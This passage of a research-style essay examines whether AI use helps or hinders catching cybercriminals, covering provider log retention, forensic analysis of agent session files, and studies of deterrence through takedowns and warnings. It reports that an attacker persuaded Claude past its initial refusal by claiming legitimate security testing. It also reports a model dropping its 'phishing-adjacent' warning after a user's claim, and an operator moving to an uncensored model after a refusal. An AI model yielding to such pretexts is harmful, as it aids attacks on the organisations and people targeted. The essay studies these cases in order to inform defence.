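| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 39% (500 attacks) |

If police can make only a fixed number of arrests, an offender's risk of being caught depends mostly on how many other offenders there are. AI would therefore lower everyone's risk if it let thousands of unskilled people take up hacking, but the risk over a year would stay roughly the same if AI only made existing criminals more productive. Anthropic finds that AI lowers the skill and labour that a campaign requires, which gives some reason to expect newcomers. It also finds that AI makes previously marginal targets worth attacking, which would raise the output of existing criminals.

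The published figures on the growth of attacks don't show how much of it AI caused. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89% in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. An established gang that starts using AI could add to that total without carrying out any extra attacks. In Mexico, where the security company Kaspersky has warned of faster attacks with AI, there were 101 documented data leaks in seven weeks of 2026, according to El Financiero's *IA facilita ciberataques* (2026). That count doesn't show how many of the leaks AI made possible. CrowdStrike and Kaspersky both sell protection against such attacks.

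Caseloads were growing before AI could have had much effect. In England, the number of offences per specialist staff member rose by about 44% over five years. If each staff member still solved the same number of offences, a 1% risk of being caught for an offence would have fallen to about 0.7%, and the risk of being caught at least once over 50 offences would have fallen from 39% to about 30%. AI agents could not yet carry out attacks for several of those years, so AI explains at most part of the fall.

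One arrest can also cover many offences. Dutch police said they arrested a 24-year-old man on 15 September 2026 on suspicion of a role in ShinyHunters (Corder 2026, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*). The FBI attributes over 140 breaches to the group and says victims paid at least $70 million in ransoms (Ticong 2026, *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*). If courts eventually convict the main members, a handful of cases could account for all of these breaches.

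A large number of victims also attracts investigators. Days after the Dutch arrest, the group claimed to have broken into the FBI's jobs website, and by 10 October the authorities had publicly announced three arrests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI arrests another hacker connected to ShinyHunters, Patel says*. Police spend more time on some attackers than others, so someone who uses AI to hit 140 organisations instead of 14 may raise his own risk of being caught while lowering the risk for less conspicuous criminals. It is unclear whether any of the people arrested are among the affiliates in Anthropic's report.

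### The unsolved breach of Mexican government systems

In the best-known case of an AI-assisted attacker escaping identification, a hacker broke into several Mexican government agencies, beginning in December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found that the hacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to find and exploit at least 20 security flaws and steal up to 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records. Security Boulevard reports that Claude resisted at first, until the hacker persuaded it that the work was part of a legitimate search for security flaws. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to press reports quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

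According to Dataconomy, Gambit says that ChatGPT produced thousands of reports with plans ready to carry out, but OpenAI says that its tools refused the requests.

Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes a single operator who compromised nine agencies, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and* attributes the attack to a small group. If a group was responsible, the case is weaker evidence that AI makes accomplices unnecessary.

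Gambit's researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers that the attacker controlled. From it they learned in detail how the attack worked, but apparently not who was behind it. Gambit suggested that a foreign government might be involved but did not tie the attack to any known group. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

Nobody appears to have publicly named a suspect in the government breach by early December 2026. In October, in a separate case, the security firm Straiker linked a group that used Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok to an alleged front company in Mexico, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). That group is accused of targeting more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America.

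The fact that the attacker in the Mexican case has not been publicly named is weak evidence that AI protected them. Police solved few intrusions before AI, and investigations are slow. The hacker whom Krebs identifies as the Dutch ShinyHunters suspect was selling a stolen database in September 2021, but a court did not convict him of a series of data thefts until 2023. Police may know more about the Mexican case than they have made public. Account and connection records at Anthropic and OpenAI could still help identify the attacker, unless the accounts were stolen and the attacker's connections were well hidden.

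## The view that using AI gives investigators new evidence

On this view, attackers who use AI create evidence that investigators would not otherwise have. A hacker who types his own commands seldom writes down why. If he hands the work to an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, he has to tell it what he wants, and both the provider and the agent software may save his instructions. Gambit's researchers could reconstruct the Mexican breach because servers that the attacker controlled still held records of it.

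OpenAI made an early version of the argument in 2024. CTech's *Hackers turn to AI for cyber attacks, but unwittingly reveal their plans* reports OpenAI's claim that hostile accounts had given it "unique insights" into attackers' tools and infrastructure, often before the attackers used them. The article cautions that OpenAI has an interest in appearing able to detect misuse. The same caution applies to most of the evidence for this view, which comes from AI companies and security firms.

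### What a provider can record

Someone who opens a ChatGPT account may give OpenAI a name, contact details, a date of birth and, for a paid plan, payment information. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, the company also collects the network address, the time of each request, the type of browser and the device's identifiers. It estimates the user's general location from the network address. It also stores prompts, uploaded files and data from other services the user has connected to ChatGPT.

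A single prompt may reveal little, but a year of prompts from one account can show which languages someone writes in, what hours they keep and which projects they work on. OpenAI's policy allows it to share this information with the authorities when the law requires it, and also when OpenAI decides that a user has broken the law or its terms, so it can make a referral without waiting for legal process. Separate contracts, not this policy, cover the content that business customers send through the API.

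### How long the records last

The data retention periods below are the default settings in 2026, as described in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its developer documentation; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*; and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Service | Ordinary requests | Deleted or temporary chats | Suspected misuse |
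|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer, with no fixed limit |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most features | Not applicable | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
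| Google Gemini apps | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | 72 hours for temporary chats | Longer, with no fixed limit |

Suppose an attacker sends his requests through an API on 1 March and the victim reports the break-in on 10 April. The provider will have deleted the requests by 31 March unless it flagged them. If the attacker used an ordinary ChatGPT account and never cleared his history, the chats may still be there a year later. OpenAI may keep payment records even longer than the chats, for accounting and disputes.

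Records that survive can also be of little use to the police. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, but disconnects them from the user's account before outside reviewers see them. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat's safety scores for five years longer than the chat itself, but without the chat, a score shows only that software once rated the chat suspicious.

Deleting a chat does not always destroy it. Providers can keep material they need for security or legal reasons. For several months in 2025, a court order in a lawsuit by *The New York Times* required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

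### What business customers can switch off

With OpenAI's approval, a business can keep its prompts and answers out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs. Under the strictest arrangement, zero data retention, OpenAI does not store this content after processing a request. It still collects account information, usage statistics and billing records, so police could learn who the customer was but not what they asked.

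Such contracts make misuse harder to detect when it is spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company therefore required customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days' storage from 9 June 2026. Many regulated firms found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can hold the logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Meanwhile, eligible businesses can use some of these models with zero retention for a limited time, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

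OpenAI chose a similar split in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the suspected misuse but cannot read the content, even after an alert.

These systems move the evidence from the provider to the customer. If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank may have a log of what he did, and it has good reason to give that log to the police. If the customer is a criminal's front company, the criminal controls the log. But he would first have to pass the provider's approval process, which a lone amateur with a new account is unlikely to try.

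### From an automated flag to a ban

Software checks requests as they arrive, but a single request often looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each might look like an ordinary question, and the pattern appears only when the system compares them.

Some business customers must let Anthropic store their conversations. Anthropic says its staff cannot read these conversations by default, and it deletes them after 30 days unless software flags them. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each access. If the reviewers confirm misuse, investigators can look for related accounts, and the company can close them.

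In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later traced to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. AI companies also get leads from others, as when WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to a scam operation in Cambodia.

OpenAI may keep a banned account's data for longer, which preserves evidence for the police. But the ban also warns the attacker, who can wipe his own machine and open an account elsewhere.

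### From an account to a person

A victim's server usually shows that someone broke in, but not which AI service the attacker used. Police are therefore most likely to obtain a provider's logs if the provider finds the misuse itself, or if police already have a suspect or an account name. Even then, they have to connect the account to a person.

A payment card is the most direct link to the person behind an AI account, since the bank that issued it should know the holder. A network address can lead to an internet provider's customer, unless the user hid behind a proxy. An email address can connect the account to activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case report, describes a cluster of accounts that the company banned for work on phishing, meaning messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The email address behind at least one account had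 reportedly also sent phishing messages.

The reused address tied a ChatGPT account to an attack that other researchers had already documented. Some of the users' code also overlapped with known malware, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI concluded that the activity was consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence, but it did not name anyone. Reusing an address would be more dangerous for a fraudster within reach of the police, because the police could also ask his email company for its records.

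Investigators can use behaviour to link accounts when the account details don't connect them. In another report from the same month, also titled *Cyber Operation*, OpenAI linked several accounts to one Russian-speaking operator who was building tools to steal passwords. He used proxies, which made his network addresses poor evidence, but he kept returning to the same code in different conversations. The accounts' users also posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

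People also use chatbots for office work, which can reveal far more than requests for code. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its members asked ChatGPT to write to victims, draft staff announcements and translate conversations about visas. They also kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and fines, which could help detectives work out who gave the orders. But some chats mentioned detention and escape attempts, so the person using an account may have been a victim of trafficking. OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities.

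### Records on the attackers' own machines

Many AI programming agents save a history of each session on the computer where they run. Neither the provider's deletion schedule nor a zero-retention contract affects that copy.

The most complete example came to light in mid-2026, when the owner of a hacked server found that the intruder was using it to attack others. The owner copied the intruder's working folder and gave it to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. The group's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The session logs contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents ran and the models' written reasoning. Together with other files in the folder, they documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

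Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker had also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home network address to the agent. The researchers believe that he is a young man in Addis Ababa. They needed no data from Anthropic or OpenAI to reach that conclusion.

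The account details alone could have misled investigators. The attacker had copied Claude from a software developer's server, which he broke into on 2 February 2026, and the developer's earlier sessions came with it. Anyone who assumed the folder was one person's work would have attributed the hacking to the developer, or months of harmless website design to the hacker. OALABS separated the two people's sessions by putting them in chronological order.

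Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, studied a larger collection of such files in August 2026, from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and the programming tool Cursor. In one set, folder names contained an operator's username. Another set came from a man who was building a system to send tens of millions of emails from the domain of a defunct social network, and Talos matched him to the person who had registered the domain.

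Language gave weaker clues, because knowing which language a suspect speaks still leaves millions of people. Talos judged with medium confidence that one thief of passwords and access keys was a French speaker, because he wrote his notes in French. Another operator wrote almost entirely in colloquial Turkish. That made Türkiye a plausible location, but Talos stressed that it did not prove the operator was there.

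Researchers at the security company CloudSEK found similar evidence about an operator who mainly targeted cryptocurrency firms. He controlled his agents through Telegram, and his working folder held their transcripts and his own command history.

### Evidence of intent

Many computer crimes depend on what the offender knew. Under the British Computer Misuse Act, for example, unauthorised access is an offence only if the person knew he had no permission. Log files from a victim's server show what someone did, but a defendant can say he was testing the system or made a mistake. His prompts to an AI may show what he thought he was doing.

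The man in the OALABS case told Claude he was running authorised security tests, but then asked it to estimate what the stolen data might be worth in ransom. Claude ranked the companies by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine". A hired tester has no reason to price his clients' data for extortion. In one of the Talos cases, a man who said he was testing his home network's defences later complained that his "bots" were not connecting. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

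Chats can also help the defence. When the bulk emailer asked whether his plan was legal, the model warned him that it was "phishing-adjacent", which a prosecutor could use to show that he knew the risk. But when he claimed that the recipients were former members of his site, the model reversed its answer and said that the subject lines were accurate. He could argue that he relied on that answer. Talos also found files from an apparently genuine security researcher, whose instructions listed the systems he had permission to test. That record would be a reason to drop any case against him.

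A request to a chatbot does not prove that a crime took place. OpenAI could not check what its Russian-speaking user did outside ChatGPT, or whether the Cambodian scammers' victims lost the sums mentioned in the chats. OALABS found nothing to confirm that the Addis Ababa suspect made money. Prosecutors therefore have to match a chat to a victim's records.

Agents can give investigators more evidence than chatbots do, because their session files can hold commands and results as well as requests. In two sessions that Talos recovered, an agent took more than 4,200 actions for a Chinese-speaking operator who was trying to watch private camera feeds. A complete agent log shows step by step how an act led to its harm, although Liu and Xu expect AI to obscure that connection.

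### AI as an investigator's tool

Reading thousands of sessions by hand would take most police forces too long. OALABS had Claude write a program that sorted the logs, although Claude's safeguards blocked some of the requests. OpenAI's investigators have used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise the conversations of hostile accounts.

Language models can also match anonymous accounts to named people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models extract identifying clues from people's writing, search for profiles with similar clues and compare the most likely candidates. In one test, they matched pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. At best, their method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best method without language models found almost none at that level of accuracy.

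If 1,000 anonymous accounts all have a true match, those rates give 680 correct names and about 76 wrong ones. Police work is harder because many hackers' aliases will have no counterpart among the named profiles. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 do, and the system correctly identifies 68 of them but also proposes a name for 5% of the other 900. It would then name 45 innocent people, and about 40% of its matches would be wrong. Investigators could use these matches as leads, but they would need separate evidence to make an arrest.

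In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which AI model wrote a C program. It told two closely related OpenAI models apart 97.6% of the time and identified the right model out of five 95.4% of the time. Errors are likely to be more common in practice, because real samples may come from a model the classifier was not trained to recognise, or from several models and a human editor.

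Correctly identifying the model does not identify the person who used it. It could still help detectives who have only the malicious program and do not know which provider to approach. If the model has open weights, there may be no provider to ask.

### Attackers who leave less behind

Offenders can avoid leaving much of this evidence by opening accounts with false details, deleting their chats or working through someone else's account. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*) that the files his team studied were online only because hackers had exposed them by mistake. Talos also found signs that some of these hackers were using AI accounts stolen from companies.

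Running a model at home leaves no log with a provider, but the agent software may still save a session history on the machine. When a mainstream model refused to help a Spanish-speaking operator attack apps on Telegram, he switched to an uncensored model, which complied. Talos still recovered his instructions, the agent's reports and its diary of the attacks. But police can use a local file only after someone has found the machine, whereas a provider can notice misuse before anyone suspects the user.

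The known cases probably make AI users look more careless than they are. Researchers find attackers who left a server open, and providers describe the accounts they caught. Neither group can count the attackers it missed, so 14 documented break-ins by one amateur are weak evidence of how often AI records could identify an attacker.

In the figures set out earlier, investigators identified a suspect in 10% of recorded cases, and 64 in 10,000 offences ended in a conviction. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the cases without a suspect involved an AI service or agent, and that investigators could identify the attacker from its records in 5% of those. Identifications would rise to 12.25%. If convictions rose in proportion, they would increase by more than a fifth, to about 78 in 10,000, but over 99% of offences would still end without one. If the records identified only 1% of attackers,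 convictions would reach just 67 in 10,000.

The share may be higher among newcomers who, like the Addis Ababa suspect, do not know how to hide. But they can ask AI for help with hiding too. The users in OpenAI's phishing case asked ChatGPT for simple ways to disguise their code, such as renaming functions and hiding text inside it.

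## Does a higher risk of arrest reduce cybercrime?

Provider logs could reduce cybercrime by helping police jail offenders, or by deterring other offenders who hear about the arrests. Deterrence could have a much larger effect, but it depends on offenders responding to risk. The argument that AI will encourage cybercrime by making attackers harder to catch depends on the same response, because a lower risk can encourage only people whom the old risk deterred.

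As Nagin found, the risk of apprehension deters crime offline. The evidence that perceived risk deters crime is weaker. *The Empirical Status of Deterrence Theory*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Pratt, Cullen and colleagues, found that people who thought they were likely to be caught offended somewhat less. This link shrank, often to almost nothing, in studies that controlled for other influences such as delinquent friends.

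Controlling for another factor can make an apparent deterrent effect disappear. In an invented example, 30% of 300 teenagers whose friends hack also hack, compared with 3% of 300 teenagers without such friends, regardless of how likely they think they are to be caught. Among those with friends who hack, 200 think the risk of being caught is low and 100 think it is high. Among the others, 100 think it is low and 200 think it is high. Overall, 21% of those who see a low risk hack, compared with 12% of those who see a high risk. Perceived risk therefore seems to deter hacking, but the difference disappears when teenagers are compared within each group.

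Cybercrime researchers can often count attacks automatically, week by week, and see how the number changes after the police act, but it is harder to tell why it changed.

### Warnings on decoy computers

The closest thing to a laboratory test uses decoy computers, which researchers put online for hackers to break into. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set some decoys to display a warning after an intruder got in, and others to display nothing. They recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in a first experiment and 3,768 intrusions on 502 computers in a second.

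The warning did not make intruders leave at once or return less often, but it did significantly shorten their visits, an example of restrictive deterrence. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on computers with fast connections. If a faster machine is worth more to an intruder, this fits the decision rule of Nagin and colleagues, in which a larger gain justifies a larger risk.

In a similar experiment, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested whether a notice of monitoring made intruders type fewer commands. *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022), a short review of such experiments, reports that it did so only in the longest intrusions. The review describes the experiments' results as mixed and says the main criticism is that many of the "intruders" were automated scripts,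 which the threat of prison cannot deter.

Later tests support that criticism. In one repeat of the original experiment, the average intrusion lasted about 15 seconds with the banner and 23 seconds without, which is very short for a person exploring a stranger's computer. Another researcher repeated the test for a year on the same university network, adding a third group of decoys that displayed nonsense text of the same length as the warning. In that test, the warning did not shorten intrusions. In a second year-long test, intruders had to solve a puzzle designed to tell people from software, and very few were people. A script may stop early because it cannot handle unexpected text.

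The decoy experiments are therefore weak evidence that warnings deter human hackers. Their results are even harder to interpret when AI agents carry out the attacks, because an agent can process a warning that the person who deployed the agent may never see.

### A treaty that made police cooperate

The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, is meant to help countries pursue offenders across borders. Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang tested whether it deterred denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. They compared attacks on computers in 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008, according to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017). Of these countries, 23 had signed the treaty, 12 of them with reservations that exempted them from parts of it.

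Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by 11.8% on average, and by up to 68.7% in countries that enforced it in full. Attacks did not fall in countries that enforced it with reservations, and they rose in countries that did not enforce it. The researchers attribute the rise to attackers choosing other targets. If the rise was as large as the fall elsewhere, the treaty did not reduce the total number of attacks.

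One reservation is especially relevant to AI companies' logs. Some countries opted out of preserving stored computer data for foreign police, and they were attacked more. The researchers infer that attackers worry about international cooperation. If so, attackers were already responding twenty years ago to the chance that police abroad could obtain stored records. But governments choose whether to make reservations, and countries that commit to the whole treaty may also have better police and better protected networks, so some of the difference may have other causes.

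The study also counts attacks by the victims' location, although the treaty mainly threatens attackers. In an earlier paper, *Cyber Attacks*, two of the same researchers looked at where attacks came from. Wang and Kim (2009) used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the treaty cut attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. The apparent origin can be a hijacked computer, though, so it does not always show where the attacker lives.

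### Takedowns of attack-for-hire sites

The most detailed evidence concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month. Many of their customers are young people who want to knock opponents out of online games. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy servers that record these requests, which lets them count the attacks and identify the victims, but not identify the attackers.

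*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these records to model the number of attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019. The model allowed for a rising trend and for seasonal changes, since attacks increase in school holidays. The paper then measured how far attacks fell below the expected number around police operations and court cases. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the larger takedowns that began in December 2022, using four sets of attack data. The table shows the measured falls in attacks worldwide.

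| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing of a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
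| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 booter addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 booter addresses, May 2023 | No significant change | None | Vu and colleagues |

These falls are large but too short to reduce a year's attacks by much. A 32% fall lasting ten weeks cuts the yearly total by about 6%, and a 30% fall lasting six weeks cuts it by about 3.5%.

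Collier's team looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, then matched those drops to events. Their timeline for the period lists about a dozen events, so a few matches could be coincidence. Events also overlapped. In one of the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its market, police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter users. Closing the market may therefore have reduced attacks less than the table suggests, and the arrests more.

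The December 2018 operation is the clearest case in that study. The FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses, which took seven services offline at once. Attacks fell by 49% on American targets and 27% on British ones, but hardly changed on French ones. Collier and colleagues suggest that France's large French-speaking booter market may have shielded it. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined the same operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter resume quickly under a new address.

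The first wave of the later campaign took down half of the booters then operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. All four datasets showed a significant drop in attacks, and in the Cambridge records the weekly number fell from about 45,000 to 25,000. But attacks also dip around many Christmases, and two of the four datasets showed a significant fall at the same time of year in 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on what the police achieved.

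### Where the customers went

Displacement means offenders respond to police action by changing their method, place or supplier instead of stopping. After the first wave of seizures in December 2022, 25 of the 48 booters reopened, half of them within 19 hours. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time, all of them reopened. Operators had become quicker at buying a new address and getting a site running on it.

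Visits to the reopened sites stayed 80% to 90% below their old level, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that users switched to new booters or to other services or methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves of seizures. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, so many users already knew of alternatives.

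Displacement can also make a takedown look more effective than it was, because offenders who switch methods may disappear from some records and be counted as deterred. After the 2018 operation, the number of attacks recorded by the Cambridge decoys stayed flat, while the booters' own counters kept rising from March 2019. Collier and colleagues think attackers were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic straight to the victim, so the decoys don't detect it.

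But displacement was incomplete. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, and two of their operators put their website addresses and source code up for sale or looked for freelance work. The researchers paraphrased one as writing that the income was "risky and unsustainable". Extra demand can also crash smaller booters, so they cannot always absorb displaced customers. A takedown can therefore drive some people out of the market permanently, even while total attacks recover.

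### Fear or inconvenience

Attacks may fall after a takedown because the booter's customers have nowhere to buy them, so the fall does not show that anyone was afraid of arrest. In the decision rule, losing a supplier raises the costs unrelated to sanctions but does not change the chance of apprehension.

Court cases help to separate deterrence from disruption, because a sentence handed down long after an arrest doesn't close any websites. If attacks fall when a court sentences an operator, the news has probably deterred some people. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks after the vDOS sentencing. They fell further after the Mirai sentencing, but other events at the time may have disrupted the market. Other cases had no clear effect. For example, attacks did not drop significantly when a British court gave the 19-year-old who ran Titaniumstresser two years in custody in April 2017. Collier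 and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect.

They also doubt that they observed classical deterrence, in which offenders weigh up a higher risk. Booter users have long told each other that the attacks are minor and effectively legal, and police messages may work by showing that this is untrue. If so, the same messages would have less effect on someone who breaks into a company and demands a ransom, since he already knows that it is a crime.

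There is some direct evidence that perceptions of the risk of arrest changed. Vu and colleagues analysed 1,704 posts on HackForums from October 2022 to September 2023. Some users thought arrest was more likely than users had five years earlier, when forum posts mostly mocked the British police's ability. Claims that booters are legal had also become much rarer. But few posts expressed fear of arrest, and people who post on a forum may differ from those who buy attacks. In the booters' own Telegram channels, weekly messages fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months, which could reflect fear, boredom or a broken service.

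The police also tried to make the market seem dangerous. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters that let visitors register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. The sites drew 7,001 visits in about two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December 2022, and were mostly inactive a week later. Their effect on attacks cannot be separated from that of the takedowns happening at the same time.

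### Police advertisements

Advertisements are a better test of fear and information, because they leave every booter running. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid Google to show British users a warning when they searched for terms related to booters. Attacks on British targets had been growing throughout 2017, but the slope of the British trend then fell from 3.2 to about zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the adverts ended.

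The result is striking for a campaign that cost a few thousand pounds, but it comes from one country. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tests whether it holds for similar campaigns that Dutch police coordinated in 2021 and 2022. The study uses two million attacks recorded by the same Cambridge decoys to compare six countries, where seven campaigns ran, with six European countries that had none. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which measures whether attacks changed more in the countries with adverts than in the others over the same weeks.

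The advertising campaigns had no consistent measured effect on attacks. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign, and the other five campaigns produced no statistically significant change. However, the method could easily have missed a useful effect because each comparison included so few countries. In Denmark, for instance, the best estimate was a fall of 27%, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about half to a rise of about 12%.

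The difference from Britain has several possible explanations. Moneva and Leukfeldt note that the NCA was also visiting booter users at home during its campaign, and a home visit is harder to ignore than an advert. All of the NCA's adverts threatened legal consequences, while some of the later ones appealed to fairness or friendship. Moneva and Leukfeldt also suggest that the original finding may not have been robust.

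An advert can only deter people who notice it. Over 14 weeks in 2021, Moneva and colleagues tested four messages on Dutch users who searched for attack-related terms. The adverts appeared about 71,000 times and got 4,457 clicks. When they appeared at the top of the results, 9.3% of those shown a message about ruining games for friends clicked on it, compared with 7.6% for a message that attacks are illegal. About 85% of visitors left the linked page immediately, and fewer than 500 of some 3,200 new visitors stayed.

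The click rate may understate how well the legal warning deterred attacks, because someone who reads in the headline that an attack is illegal and gives up the idea has no reason to click. Only a count of later attacks could settle whether it does.

### Offenders whom police cannot reach or frighten

Critics of deterrence online argue that many offenders live where the police cannot arrest them. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on American and most European targets fell significantly while those on Russian targets did not, which fits this argument. Collier and colleagues link the difference to Russia's approach to extradition. But by their country estimates, attacks on Russian targets fell by a third after another operation, in December 2018, although they write in their discussion that Russia saw no significant drop.

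Many booter customers, at least, are within reach of the police. Visitors from the United States made up 37% of visits to the seized sites, against 4% from Russia and 6% from China. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite records from one booter in which 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets also came from the Netherlands. Few visitors to the seized sites hid their location. Only about 2% of visits came through a known public proxy, and none came through Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. The police could have identified many of these people, but they generally go after the operators and prefer to warn the users, whom they believe to be mostly minors.

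Police action can also provoke offenders to retaliate. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues interpret as revenge. Attacks fell elsewhere during that time, so the operation may have deterred some offenders and provoked others. Because one customer can launch many attacks, a count of attacks cannot show whether many people reacted or only a few.

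Teenagers who attack for fun may nonetheless be easier to deter than thieves, because they have little to gain. Under the decision rule, with the same invented sanction as before, a thief who expects a net gain of $10,000 accepts any risk of arrest below 10%, but a teenager who values the fun at $20 accepts only a risk below 0.02%. A police campaign that raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.1% would therefore deter the teenager but not the thief. Researchers can study booter users more easily than other offenders, so the evidence probably overstates how readily data thieves and ransomware gangs would respond.

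A further weakness of these studies is that nobody asked the same offenders what risk they expected both before and after the police acted. Attack counts partly make up for this because they do not rely on what offenders claim. But Maimon's team could not see what intruders were thinking, and Vu's team had to infer offenders' thinking from forum posts. If attacks stay level after an arrest, offenders may have heard about it and not cared, or they may never have heard, which would be much easier for the police to fix.

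### A warning inside an AI service

None of the studies above tested a warning or a notice of monitoring inside an AI service. The search adverts are the nearest equivalent, because they appeared just after someone typed a request suggesting an interest in attacking. Their results ranged from a halt in growth in Britain to no clear effect in other countries. The monitoring notice on decoy computers was closer in wording to what an AI service might show, but it reached mostly scripts rather than people.

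Warnings appear to have worked better against some other behaviour. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some banners halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography site. After Google and Microsoft introduced warnings and blocked results for searches related to child abuse material, such searches fell by an estimated 67% over a year. The warnings probably explain only part of that fall, since the blocking made those searches less useful.

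An AI provider could make a more believable threat than a police advert, because it may already know who the user is. It could also test a warning notice by showing it to a random half of the accounts that its software flags for a suspicious request. If 10% of flagged accounts would otherwise make another such request within a month, and the notice cut that to 7%, the provider would need about 1,350 accounts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

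Even then, the provider would not know whether the users had given up or switched to a competitor or an open-weight model, just as the Cambridge decoys could not detect attackers who changed their method. A notice, like a ban, might also prompt a careful attacker to hide his activity. The provider would then have deterred some amateurs but lost evidence against someone more dangerous.

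## What offenders believe about AI and getting caught

A warning on an AI service, or an arrest based on its logs, deters only people who think using the service could get them caught. No survey seems to have asked cybercriminals how likely they think it is that an AI company will help the police find them. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of criminal forums, where members trade stolen data, tools and advice.

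### Fear of the police in forum posts

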